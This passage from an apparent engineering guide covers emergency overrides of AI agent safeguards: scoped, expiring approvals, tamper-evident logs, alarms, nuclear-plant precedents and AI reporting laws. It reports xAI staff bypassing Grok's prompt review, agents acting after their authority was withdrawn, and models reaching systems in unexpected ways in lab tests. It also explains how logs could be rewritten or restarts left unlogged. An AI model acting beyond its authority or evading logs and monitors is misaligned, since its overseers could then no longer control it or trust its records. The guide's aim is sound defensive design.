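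Teams that used peer review, or had no approval process, did better overall than teams that needed approval from outside, for example from a manager or a committee. Outside approval was associated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, but was not correlated with the proportion of changes that failed. DORA's 2019 report similarly found that organisations requiring this kind of approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures.

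These are correlations, so outside approval may not have caused the poor performance. A company with fragile old systems may release slowly because of them and add a committee after a bad failure. The results come from a non-random sample of people describing their own teams, and they concern ordinary software changes. They are weak evidence about emergencies, but they give the shop some reason to choose another engineer who knows the checkout as its second approver, rather than a director who does not.

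### Approval before or after the act

Many IT departments follow ITIL, a set of guidelines that distinguishes three kinds of change. Standard changes are routine and approved in advance. Normal changes are assessed individually. Emergency changes are assessed faster, often by fewer people, and the team may test less and finish the paperwork later.

There seem to be no good published figures comparing how often emergency and normal changes fail. Such figures would also be hard to interpret, because people make emergency changes to systems that are already broken, often at night and with little information. A higher failure rate would therefore not prove that the lighter approval was to blame. For example, Knight Capital's engineers made the losses worse by removing the new code from seven working servers, but a second engineer with the same information might well have agreed to it.

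A company could compare its own emergency changes with and without a second approver. But engineers are more likely to find a second approver when the problem is mild enough that they have time to look for one, so the comparison would make approval look more effective than it is.

Google requires approval before some actions and checks others afterwards. With the emergency flag, the developer submits a justification and goes ahead, and other people look into it later. Barrett et al. also describe a fast form of prior approval, in which a colleague approves a risky action directly so that the engineer can skip the slower code review.

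Prior approval is better than later review when someone is available, because it can prevent a mistake. The shop could require it by default and let the engineer act alone if nobody on the list answers within five minutes. An engineer acting alone could suspend approval only for changes that are easy to undo, and would have to keep calling the people on the list. Silence should count as a refusal for ordinary approval prompts, but in an emergency waiting also does harm, so it is reasonable to let the engineer take a smaller step when nobody answers.

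### Rules that software enforces

All these rules depend on people being unable to bypass them. Two incidents in 2025 suggest that staff at Elon Musk's company xAI could bypass its review of the system prompt for its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user's question. Grok is not an agent, but the prompt review was a safeguard in the same sense, and xAI does not describe an emergency or an authorised override in either case.

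In February, users noticed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The company reversed the change after users pointed it out. Babuschkin thought the system was "working as it should", because users could read the prompts. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change, so a review may have taken place and failed.

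At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced in full, called the change unauthorised and said that the "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". The company promised three fixes:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change.
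- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI did not explain how the person got around the review. The second promise suggests that the review was mainly a rule, or that the software enforcing it had a gap, since employees evidently could change the prompt without review. The other two fixes help people notice a bad change after it has gone live, which is also how users caught the one in February.

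Developers can also change what a chatbot does without editing its prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that by April Grok had stopped repeating its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. If xAI used other controls, such as further training, a review that covered only the prompt would have missed them.

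Google enforces the review in software. Before a program can run under a service's identity, an automatic check determines whether its code and settings meet that service's policy. If they do not, the program is blocked, even if the person launching it has permission to do so. Some services have looser policies, and the emergency flag bypasses the check, but using the flag leaves a record and alerts the security team.

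The shop can check whether its systems enforce the approval requirement by asking an engineer to try to turn on skip-all without approval, using a copy of those systems. If the setting turns on, the requirement is written down but not enforced.

### When the login system is down

An approval procedure that runs on the company's normal login system will fail whenever that system does. Microsoft therefore advises companies to keep emergency accounts independent of any outside service that confirms identities, and to give them a different login method from the one administrators normally use. If administrators usually log in with a phone app, the emergency account should use a physical security key.

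Microsoft also exempts these accounts from rules that could block a login, such as a requirement to use an approved device, but the security key still protects them. If a login depends on a device, that device should be able to connect through two networks that are unlikely to fail together, such as the office Wi-Fi and a mobile network.

Emergency instructions also need to be stored somewhere that doesn't depend on the infrastructure that may fail. AWS considers neglecting this the most dangerous common mistake, and recommends giving on-call engineers offline copies.

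Only practice can show whether these arrangements work. Microsoft recommends testing emergency accounts at least every 90 days, including whether the alarms go off. AWS suggests talking through the procedure every quarter and carrying it out in full twice a year, away from live systems. Facebook's engineers had regularly rehearsed large failures, which Facebook says helped them avoid overloading services when restarting them. But they had never rehearsed losing the whole network that connected the data centres. A drill at the shop should therefore remove something people rely on. For example, the engineer could try the emergency account from home, with their normal login disabled and the company wiki switched off.

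A failed login system is rarely a reason to give the agent more freedom. If engineers cannot log in, they probably cannot watch the agent or stop it either. They should use the emergency account to restore their own access and keep the agent paused until they have it.

### A completed authorisation

In another invented outage at the online shop, a faulty setting reaches 60 checkout servers at 02:10 on a Saturday. The service that handles approvals shares a database with the checkout, so approvals now arrive late or not at all. The engineers can still log in and watch the agent. They use a form that works without the database:

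| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the emergency? | 35% of payments have failed since 02:10; the trigger is 20% for ten minutes |
| Why can't the agent wait for approval? | the approval service is failing too |
| Why not make the repair by hand? | it would take one engineer about three hours, at three minutes a server; the agent needs about ten minutes |
| Which safeguard goes off? | approval for correcting this one setting and restarting the 60 checkout servers |
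| What stays on? | approval for all other live changes, the ban on deletion, the log, the alarms and the stop button |
| What is the compensating safeguard? | the engineer checks the first two servers before the agent continues, then watches the log with the stop button ready |
| Who asked? | the engineer on call, at 02:24 |
| Who approved? | the second engineer on call, by phone at 02:28, before the override began |
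| When does it end? | at 02:58 automatically, or earlier if payments recover |
| Who confirms that approval is back on? | the second engineer |
| Who reviews the decision? | the head of operations, on Monday |

The engineer had first asked for the skip-all setting. The second engineer refused because the repair involved only one setting on one group of servers, then approved the narrower request four minutes later.

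## Setting limits and automatic expiry

The override that the second engineer approved covered one setting on 60 servers and ended after 30 minutes, so it limited the agent's systems, actions and time. The shop could also have limited the number of changes and the money the agent could spend. Each kind of limit prevents some mistakes and allows others:

| Limit | In the checkout outage | Prevents | Still allows |
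|---|---|---|---|
| Time | ends at 02:58 | a forgotten override | any number of bad changes before 02:58 |
| Number of uses | 65 restarts, which leaves room for five retries | endless repetition | 65 bad restarts |
| Named systems | the 60 checkout servers | damage to other services | damage to the checkout |
| Named actions | correct this setting, restart | deletions and new accounts | restarting all 60 servers at once |
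| Spending | $50 of extra computing | renting hundreds of new servers | harmful changes that cost nothing |

A time limit alone is a weak control on an agent because agents work so fast. In half an hour, an engineer who needs three minutes per server can change ten servers, while an agent that needs about ten seconds per server could change 180. A company that reuses its staff time limits for an agent may therefore give it much more freedom than intended, unless the company also limits the number of changes.

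Narasimha proposes budgets for an agent's tool calls, changes per period, language model use and spending. The design also includes a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and hands the problem to a person when the agent has repeatedly failed to repair the same thing, when the safeguards have repeatedly refused its requests, or when a change has not improved the measurement that prompted it. Without the breaker, an agent might keep restarting a service when the fault is in the database behind it. Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice, since they can happen without an attacker. At the shop, the agent could stop if payments had not begun to recover after the first ten servers.

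Some limits should apply no matter how urgent the request is. Microsoft prevents agents from receiving many of the most powerful roles in its login system, and administrators cannot make exceptions. An engineer under pressure therefore cannot give an agent one of these roles by mistake.

### Tying an approval to one action

An override for 60 servers has to cover many actions, but an approval for a single risky action can be much narrower. Suppose the agent wants to refund $40 to a customer whom the faulty checkout charged twice. In Narasimha's design, the gateway shows the approver the requester's identity, the reason, the exact details and a preview of the effect. Each approval expires and covers only one exact call, which the gateway identifies by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the tool's name and the details. A refund of $400, or one to a different customer, would have a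 different fingerprint, so the gateway would refuse it.

The fingerprint alone would not stop the agent from making the same $40 refund twice before the approval expired. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, allows each approval to be used only once. The software uses up the approval before it carries out the action. A separate quota limits the total, so an agent with three valid approvals to send a message can still send only one if its quota is one.

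The facts behind an approval can also change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a case in which a person approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor. The request is unchanged, so its fingerprint would still match. The design therefore also ties the approval to the state of the business records, so that blocking the vendor cancels the approval.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about three agent products, all for flaws that the makers have since fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval still applied after the facts had changed, such as when someone rewrote a script after a person had approved it.

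Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check the approval again when a change takes effect, and to require a single approval to pass every part of the check. Suppose an approval for version 7 of a customer's support ticket is still valid, but somebody has withdrawn the approval for version 8, the current version. Software that checks separately for a valid approval and for one that matches the current version will find one of each, even though there is no valid approval to change version 8.

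In tests with five models, the agents mostly went ahead after losing their authority if nobody told them, even when they could have looked it up. Prompt notices prevented nearly all of these unauthorised changes with GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer with Qwen and Gemma. Enforcement in software was more reliable. In 12 coding tasks where permission to publish had been withdrawn, a service that checked only the version still published the agent's work every time, while one that also checked the approval never did. The extra check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Such a check does not help if the rules leave out a relevant fact or the agent can reach the system another way.

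The gateway should also check that an override hasn't expired before the agent changes each server. If it checks only when the agent submits its work, the agent could submit all 60 changes at 02:57 and still be restarting servers at 03:05, after the override has expired.

### How overrides accumulate

The number of overrides in force at once depends on how many people grant and how long each one lasts:

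live overrides = overrides granted per week × average lifetime in weeks

Suppose a company much larger than the shop grants 20 overrides a week and each lasts six weeks. It will then have an average of 120 live at any time. This is Little's law from queueing theory, which multiplies the rate by the average lifetime and holds as long as both stay roughly steady. Six weeks is not a pessimistic assumption, since half of the toggles in Kubernetes lasted more than two years.

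With a four-hour expiry, the average number of live overrides falls to about 0.5 (20 × 4 hours / 168 hours in a week). Most of the time, the company would have none.

Overrides accumulate if automatic expiry sometimes fails. Suppose 20 overrides are issued each week and one of them is never removed. After a year, 52 are left over, and after two years, 104. By the end of the first year, these leftovers make up about 99% of the live overrides.

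| Change to the company's practice | Leftovers after a year | Other live overrides, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None: four-hour expiry, one in 20 never removed | 52 | 0.5 |
| Shorten the expiry to two hours | 52 | 0.2 |
| Reduce the failures to one in 100 | about 10 | 0.5 |
| Search every month and remove all leftovers | 4 at most | 0.5 |

Shortening the expiry makes almost no difference to the total, so the company should first work on overrides that fail to expire. These failures are more likely if a separate program has to switch the safeguard back on, because the override continues if that program crashes. A timer can fail, just as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September 2026. A safer design writes the end time into the override itself, and the gateway rejects the override after that time. If the gateway cannot read the end time, it should go back to requiring approval.

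### Just-in-time access

Many companies already put timers on their administrators' permissions. Under just-in-time access, people have no special permissions most of the time and activate them when a job requires it. Microsoft's *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* describes the steps in the company's cloud:

1. An administrator makes someone eligible for a role, which gives them no access yet.
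2. When the person needs the role, they request it and give a reason. They choose how long they need it and can restrict it to particular systems.
3. Depending on the role, they may have to prove their identity again or wait for someone's approval.
4. The software activates the role within seconds.
5. When the time runs out, the software removes the role, again within seconds. The person can also give it up early, but not in the first five minutes.

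Microsoft lets administrators set the maximum activation time from one to 24 hours. Even one hour would be more than enough for the online shop's agent.

AI agents can now activate roles in this way too, in a preview version. In Microsoft's example, the agent requests a role for ten minutes. Activating a role amounts to an override if the role allows changes to live systems that would normally need approval, and the shop should then require a person to approve each activation. An agent that activates a role for routine work, within limits an administrator has already set, is not overriding anything.

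Microsoft warns that some applications store a person's role and keep granting access after it expires. Signing out and back in may fix this. Before relying on expiry for an agent, the shop should let a test role expire and check whether the agent can still make changes.

Emergency administrator accounts stay permanently active, so these timers do not apply to them. The shop can still put a timer on any access an engineer grants the agent while using such an account.

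### Temporary modifications in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have managed temporary changes for decades. Their staff may install a jumper wire, connect a temporary power supply or adjust an alarm until they can make a proper repair. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects how plants control these temporary modifications. The NRC's *Inadequate Control of Temporary Modifications to Safety-Related Systems* (1989) describes problems at four plants:

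| Plant | Time allowed without full review | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Zion | up to 60 days | no effective tracking; many modifications stayed for a long time without analysis |
| Sequoyah | up to 60 days | staff routinely used the temporary procedure for permanent changes |
| Calvert Cliffs | 24 hours on a shift supervisor's decision, 14 days with two licensed operators' approval | the tracking system was out of date |
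| Fermi | not stated | staff had raised an alarm's threshold to silence it |

At Fermi, steam from a leaking valve had heated the space around the reactor to about 200°F, above its design temperature of 135°F. Staff could not repair the leak while the reactor was running, so in 1987 they raised the temperature that triggered the alarm. This stopped a constant alarm that nobody could act on, but it did not reduce the heat. Inspectors later found that the plant had not properly assessed what the heat might do to nearby cables and instruments.

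Sequoyah's staff sometimes chose the temporary procedure because the engineering department could not prepare a permanent change in time. If the normal route is slow, staff will use an easier route meant for temporary changes to make permanent ones. Both Sequoyah and Zion also allowed staff to remove a modification before its review was due, and then nobody might ever analyse it. A series of short modifications could therefore escape review, as could a series of four-hour overrides at the shop.

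The NRC chose these cases to illustrate a concern, so they do not show how common the problems were. It also noted that plants had generally met its requirements for evaluating changes.

Later guidance made fuller review depend on how long an alteration would last. According to a draft of the NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments*, written in about 2000, plants can use a maintenance risk assessment for a temporary alteration that supports maintenance. If they expect the alteration to stay in place for more than 90 days while the reactor is running, they must also carry out the evaluation that applies to changes in the plant's design, which includes deciding whether the alteration needs the NRC's approval. The alteration does not expire automatically after 90 days.

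Under the NRC's *Plant Modifications*, an inspection procedure in force since 2023, inspectors also check that the control room's drawings show each temporary modification they review and that the affected equipment is tagged. They can also check whether staff restored the equipment properly after removing a modification and what tests the staff planned. Under a newer NRC procedure, *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), inspectors are to review two modifications per site each year, temporary or permanent. If the plant relies on a compensating safeguard, they consider whether it is in place and works as intended.

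The NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019) reviewed the agency's own data and reported that these inspections found problems in a small fraction of modifications and that the number was steady. Plants may have improved since 1989, but the figures combine temporary and permanent modifications, so they are not direct evidence about temporary ones.

The comparison with software applies best to tracking. The shop's engineers need to see every active override on the screen where they watch the agent, just as plant operators need accurate drawings. They also need to consider overrides together, because two that are harmless on their own could remove both safeguards against the same mistake.

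The time limits used at nuclear plants are too long for AI agents. A company that releases new software every day could make 90 releases before a 90-day review, and its agent could make thousands of changes. For an override on a live system, a review after a few hours would be more sensible. A nuclear plant also has a documented design to return to, while the correct settings for the company's software may have changed since the override began. However, software can end an override automatically and check every server each day. At a nuclear plant, jumper wires have to be removed by hand, and only two modifications a year are sampled.

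### Restoring safeguards after use

An override can expire in the middle of a repair. If the agent has corrected only 40 of the 60 servers by 02:58, a third of the checkout is still broken. The simplest remedy is to allow extra time. A Microsoft training exercise recommends requesting two hours for a job that should take an hour and a half. The shop allowed 30 minutes for a ten-minute repair, a more generous margin, but a reasonable one for an outage.

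The agent should also work in steps, with a safe stopping point after each. It should correct and restart one server before beginning the next, and should not begin a step it cannot finish before the override expires. A warning ten minutes before expiry would give the engineers time to decide whether to extend the override. A margin in the time limit may leave the safeguard off after the repair is complete, so the override should also end as soon as payments recover.

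If renewing an override takes one click, a tired engineer will probably do it without thinking. Suppose people at the larger company renew 90% of their four-hour overrides each time they expire. The average override then lasts 40 hours, and the average number active at once rises from about 0.5 to nearly five. With a cap of one renewal, the average override lasts 7.6 hours and about 0.9 are active at once.

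The shop could allow one 30-minute renewal, with the second engineer's approval and a new explanation of why the repair is unfinished. After that, the head of operations would have to authorise a new override or the engineers would finish by hand. The cap should count every override of the same safeguard during the same outage, or people will avoid it by closing one override and opening another. This will take extra time in a long outage, and someone may have to wake the head of operations at 3:30 a.m., but an agent that has not finished a ten-minute repair after an hour is probably attempting the wrong repair.

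Some effects of an override can outlast it. An agent with broader permissions than the shop's agent might have created an account, issued a token or scheduled a nightly task. Ending the override does not undo these, and a new account could give the agent the same access again. The best remedy is to forbid the agent to create accounts or grant permissions during an override. If a repair requires a new account, that account should expire no later than the override.

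Changed settings are harder to handle, because the correction to the checkout has to stay. The next day, someone should review the list of the agent's changes and keep or undo each one. This takes minutes for 60 identical corrections, but could take days after a night with skip-all on. Nobody can undo a payment or an email this way, so the shop may want to keep the approval step for those even in an emergency.

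Finally, a safeguard can return to the wrong state. Many programs save the current setting before they change it and put it back afterwards. This fails if two overrides overlap:

| Time | Event | Approval step |
|---|---|---|
| 02:28 | override A saves the current setting, "on", and turns approval off | off |
| 02:40 | override B saves the current setting, "off" | off |
| 02:58 | override A ends and restores "on" | on |
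| 03:10 | override B ends and restores "off" | off, with no end time |

Both overrides expired on schedule, yet the approval step is off indefinitely. The approval step was also unexpectedly on from 02:58 to 03:10, while override B was active, and could have blocked a repair. The shop can avoid both problems by keeping a written list of each safeguard's normal setting and leaving a safeguard off only until the last override that needs it off has ended. Somebody has to keep the list up to date, because restoring settings from an old list could undo a legitimate change.

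A safeguard that appears to be on may still not work. If staff at a plant like Fermi switched the temperature alarm off and on again but left its threshold too high, it would stay silent. So the shop needs to test the approval step after each override. The second engineer can have the agent try to restart a spare server that no customer uses. The request should wait for approval. If the server restarts instead, the engineer should pause the agent and find out why.

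The test takes a few minutes, and the shop has to pay for a spare server. The engineer who has been watching the log should keep watching during the test, because a compensating safeguard has to last until the original one works again.

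## Logging each override and raising an alarm

The form the engineers filled in at 02:28 covers only what they planned. On Monday the head of operations will also need to know what the agent did while the approval step was off. A good record would let someone who has never seen the shop's systems, such as an auditor, work out what happened that night without asking anybody.

### What to record

A complete record of the checkout outage might look like this:

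| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person who used the override | the engineer on call, by name, from their own account |
| Approver | the second engineer, by name, by phone at 02:28 |
| Agent and model | maintenance agent 3.2, with the exact versions of its language model and its instructions |
| Suspended safeguard | approval for correcting one named setting and restarting the 60 checkout servers |
| Reason | 35% of payments failing since 02:10, and the approval service failing too |
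| Compensating safeguard | the engineer checked the first two servers by 02:33, then watched the log |
| Start | 02:28 |
| Planned end | 02:58 |
| Actual end | 02:44, when payments recovered |
| Actions | 60 corrections and 63 restarts, because three servers needed a second restart; an attached list gives the time, exact command and result of each |
| Systems changed | the 60 checkout servers |
| Refused requests | at 02:36 the agent asked to restart the checkout database, and the second engineer refused |
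| Lasting effects | the corrected setting; no new accounts, tokens or scheduled tasks |
| Safeguard restored | at 02:47 the agent tried to restart a spare server, and the request waited for approval; the second engineer confirmed this |

The model's version matters because a supplier can replace the model while the agent keeps its name. If the agent makes a strange change next month, the shop will want to know whether the same model handled this outage well.

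Refused requests are easy to leave out of a log. If the agent's refused request to restart the database were left out, the log would show only the repair. The broker in *Sovereign Execution Broker* writes a signed record each time it refuses a request, including which check failed and why. For each change it attempts, it records the start, end, result and any error, and where possible a hash of the system's state afterwards.

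A crash can leave a gap in the record if the software writes an entry only after each change. The shop's gateway should write one entry before a restart and another after it. If the second entry is missing, somebody knows to check that server. The broker similarly reserves each approval before it acts. After a crash, it checks the live system to see whether the change happened. If it can't confirm either way, it treats the approval as used.

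### Keeping the log out of reach

The agent must not be able to edit the log. Even an agent with nothing to hide could damage it, for example by deleting old files to free space on a full disk. The person using the override should not be able to edit the log either, because they may want to hide an embarrassing mistake, or an intruder may be using their account. *Sovereign Execution Broker* treats both the agent and local administrators as untrusted, so its broker writes the records itself.

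At the shop, the gateway can send each entry to a separate logging service. The gateway's credentials should allow it to add entries but not change or delete them, and the engineers on call should only be able to read them. Someone outside the on-call team should administer the service. A small shop with nobody suitable can pay an outside company to do it.

The gateway does not record what a person does directly with an emergency account. The broker's design relies on the organisation auditing those accounts separately. The shop needs to send the servers' login and command records to the logging service too, or its log will have the least detail about the most powerful accounts.

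### How a tamper-evident log works

Restricting access makes tampering harder, and a hash chain makes it easier to detect. In a chain, each entry carries the hash of the entry before it, the same kind of fingerprint that ties an approval to one exact call:

hash of entry *n* = H(text of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

H is a public formula. Changing even one character of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody can practically find a second text with the same hash. This example uses invented four-character hashes, though real ones are much longer:

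| Entry | Text | Hash of the entry before | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:28 override starts | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:43 repair finished after 63 restarts | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 02:44 override ends | b940 | 25fa |

If someone changes "63" to "60" in entry 2, the entry's hash becomes, say, e3d7, which no longer matches the b940 stored in entry 3. To hide the change, they have to recalculate entry 3 and every entry after it.

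Anyone with full control of the log can do that in seconds, because the formula is public. The chain is useful only if a copy of a recent hash exists somewhere they cannot reach. If the gateway sent 25fa to the shop's outside accountant at 02:44, the forged chain would end in a hash that doesn't match the accountant's copy. The copy also makes it possible to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end, since doing so breaks no links in the remaining chain.

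The gateway should send the hash when an override starts, every minute while it lasts, and when it ends. Sending a copy every hour would not be enough, because this override lasted 16 minutes and someone could rewrite its entire log before the next copy went out.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* relies on signatures instead. The broker signs each record with a private key, so nobody without the key can alter a record undetected. But the paper's record formats contain no hash of the previous record, and the paper assumes that nobody can delete from the log. Someone who could might remove a whole record without invalidating any other signature. A hash chain with outside copies would make the deletion detectable.

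An intact hash chain proves only that the entries have not changed since somebody copied the hash. An engineer can still type a false reason, a clock can be wrong, and a stolen login can put the wrong name on an entry. The chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent restarts a server without going through the gateway, the log will have no entry for the restart and every hash will still match.

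Finding events missing from the log requires a second, independent source. For example, each server keeps its own count of restarts. If those counts add up to 64 and the log shows 63, somebody should look for the unlogged restart. The comparison would be useless if the servers' counts came from the gateway, as the log does.

### Who gets the alarm

People may not read a log until the next day, if at all, whereas an alarm interrupts someone while they can still act. The engineer who turned on the override already knows about it, so the alarm should go to someone else. If an intruder is using the engineer's account, an alarm sent only to that account warns the intruder.

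The alarm should always go, among others, to the second engineer named as the approver, who is the person most likely to notice if somebody has forged the approval.

| Event | Who gets the alarm | How |
|---|---|---|
| An approved override starts | the approver and the head of operations | message |
| An engineer uses an override alone | the head of operations | phone call |
| The approval step is off without a current override | the second engineer and the head of operations | phone call, and the gateway pauses the agent |
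| The log stops receiving entries | the second engineer | phone call, and the gateway pauses the agent |
| Someone changes the alarm's settings | the head of operations | phone call |

The alarm should go out within a minute, because an agent that makes a change every ten seconds can make six changes in that time and 90 in 15 minutes. If someone doesn't answer, the software should call the next person on the list.

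The alarm also has to depend on the actual state of the safeguard. If it goes off only when someone submits an override form, an engineer can turn on skip-all without the form and not trigger it. A small program can check every minute whether the approval step is on and compare the result with the list of current overrides. This also catches overrides that fail to expire.

Even a prompt alarm can achieve little. After OpenAI's alert on 27 June, staff let the test continue. The message should therefore include an instruction, such as "If you did not approve this override, stop the agent now." The shop should also make few phone calls. Knight Capital's staff received 97 emails about their router before the market opened and generally did not read them.

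### Testing the alarm

A team can test the alarm by causing an override. An engineer turns off the approval step on a spare server without filling in a form, and a colleague times how long the right person takes to answer the phone. The person receiving the alarm should know that tests happen but not when. The team should repeat the test with the first contact's phone switched off and with the logging service disconnected.

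A single test is enough to find a wrong phone number, but not an occasional fault. An alarm that fails one time in ten will pass five tests in a row 59% of the time, and its chance of passing every test drops below 5% only after 29 tests. Running 29 tests would take about seven years at one every 90 days, but less than seven months at one a week. The shop can automate a weekly test that ends when the phone rings, and keep the less frequent drills to see what people do when they answer.

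An alarm may be silent because nothing is wrong or because it has broken. To make a failure noticeable, the monitoring program can send a signal every minute to a second service, which calls someone if the signal stops.

The log needs testing too. An engineer can alter an entry in a copy of the log to check that the checking program detects the change, and try to delete an entry from the real log to confirm that the service blocks the deletion. Once or twice a year, the shop could give a record to someone from another department and ask them to explain what happened. Any question they have to ask suggests that the record is missing a field.

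### Privacy, secrets and volume

A full record of an agent's work can contain passwords, tokens and customers' addresses. Anyone who breaks into the log would get all of them, and an engineer with permission to read the log might see data they could not otherwise open. The gateway should blank out passwords and tokens before it writes an entry, since nobody needs them to reconstruct an event.

Personal data is harder to log because an investigator may need it for a while and the shop may later have to delete it. Deleting text from a hash chain makes the chain look tampered with. If the shop keeps the personal data in a separate store and puts only its hash in the chain, it can delete the data without breaking any link.

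Someone who finds the hash of a phone number could recover the number by hashing every possible phone number until one matched. The software should therefore add a long random value to the data before hashing it, keep that value with the data, and delete both together.

Storage is rarely the main problem. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 8,640 actions a day. At two kilobytes each, six months of entries would fill about three gigabytes. If the shop also kept a megabyte of output from every action, it would need about 1.6 terabytes. A sensible compromise is to keep every command for the full six months, but keep the complete output only for actions during an override.

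Reading all the entries is the bigger problem, because nobody will look through 8,640 a day. Each override therefore needs its own short record, like the one above, with the detailed entries attached. If overrides are common, even the short records become unmanageable. At a Norwegian hospital, exceptional access was used so often that the log became too large to check for misuse.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

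EU rules do not yet require anyone to keep such logs. The EU has postponed the logging duties, along with other rules for high-risk AI systems, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

From then, *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system's operation. Suspending an approval step seems to count, but the article does not mention overrides. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results, only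 for certain biometric systems. It does not require tamper-evident logs.

Providers, who develop a system or have it developed, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially those on data protection, can change the period.

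Six months is too short a time to keep log entries about overrides. The shop's inventory included a test token that nobody had used for eight months, and a company that deleted its logs after six would have lost the record of who last used it and why. It would be safer to keep the record of an override for as long as the override exists and for at least six months afterwards.

Many agents will fall outside these rules. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that maintains an online shop's servers is probably not high-risk.

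### Incident reports in California and New York

Two American states require reports from frontier developers, which both laws define as those that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law, unofficially reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

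New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If it starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the report is due by 6 p.m. on Monday. A developer whose override records are scattered across several teams may struggle to establish within 72 hours what happened. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

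An override that causes no harm would almost never have to be reported. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind requires no harm, but it concerns a model deceiving its developer, whereas an override is a person's decision.

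The table applies these definitions to invented cases at an AI laboratory:

| Case | Reportable? |
|---|---|
| Staff leave a monitor off for a month, and nothing goes wrong | no |
| During a test exemption, a model breaks into another company and copies its code; nobody is hurt | probably not, unless the model also deceived the laboratory in a way that raised catastrophic risk |
| While one monitor is off, a model deceives staff to get round another, which materially increases catastrophic risk | yes, even without harm; California makes an exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour |
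| Staff lose control of a model, and someone is injured | yes |

Some harmless overrides are worth reporting. If a company left a monitor off for a month, for example, regulators could warn others before anyone gets hurt. But a duty to report every override would overwhelm the regulator with routine cases and might discourage companies from recording overrides at all. It would be more useful for companies to report a regular count, with details only of overrides that reached live systems or lasted longer than allowed.

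Large frontier developers must already send both states summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries would be a suitable place to report overrides. Neither law requires this, but New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Outside auditors may soon see records that no law requires companies to send to a regulator. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord calls for four layers of protection:

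- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives the auditors' reports

The accord itself set no dates. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on some in early December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

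| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have the board committee meet and check compliance |

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Models did this in the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, where staff had left some of the usual safeguards off. An auditor who checks only whether a control exists and works on the day of the visit would miss periods when the control was off. The minimum standards should therefore require a record of every time staff suspend a control or run a model without it.

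The pledges are voluntary and create no legal requirements, though Trump called the accord morally binding. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and show them very little. Companies that want a credible audit could send the auditor the latest hash of their override log every day, starting when they sign the contract. The auditor could then detect later changes to any entry those hashes cover. The auditor could also compare the log with the safeguards' own records to look for overrides missing from the log.

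## Reviewing use and noticing when exceptions become routine

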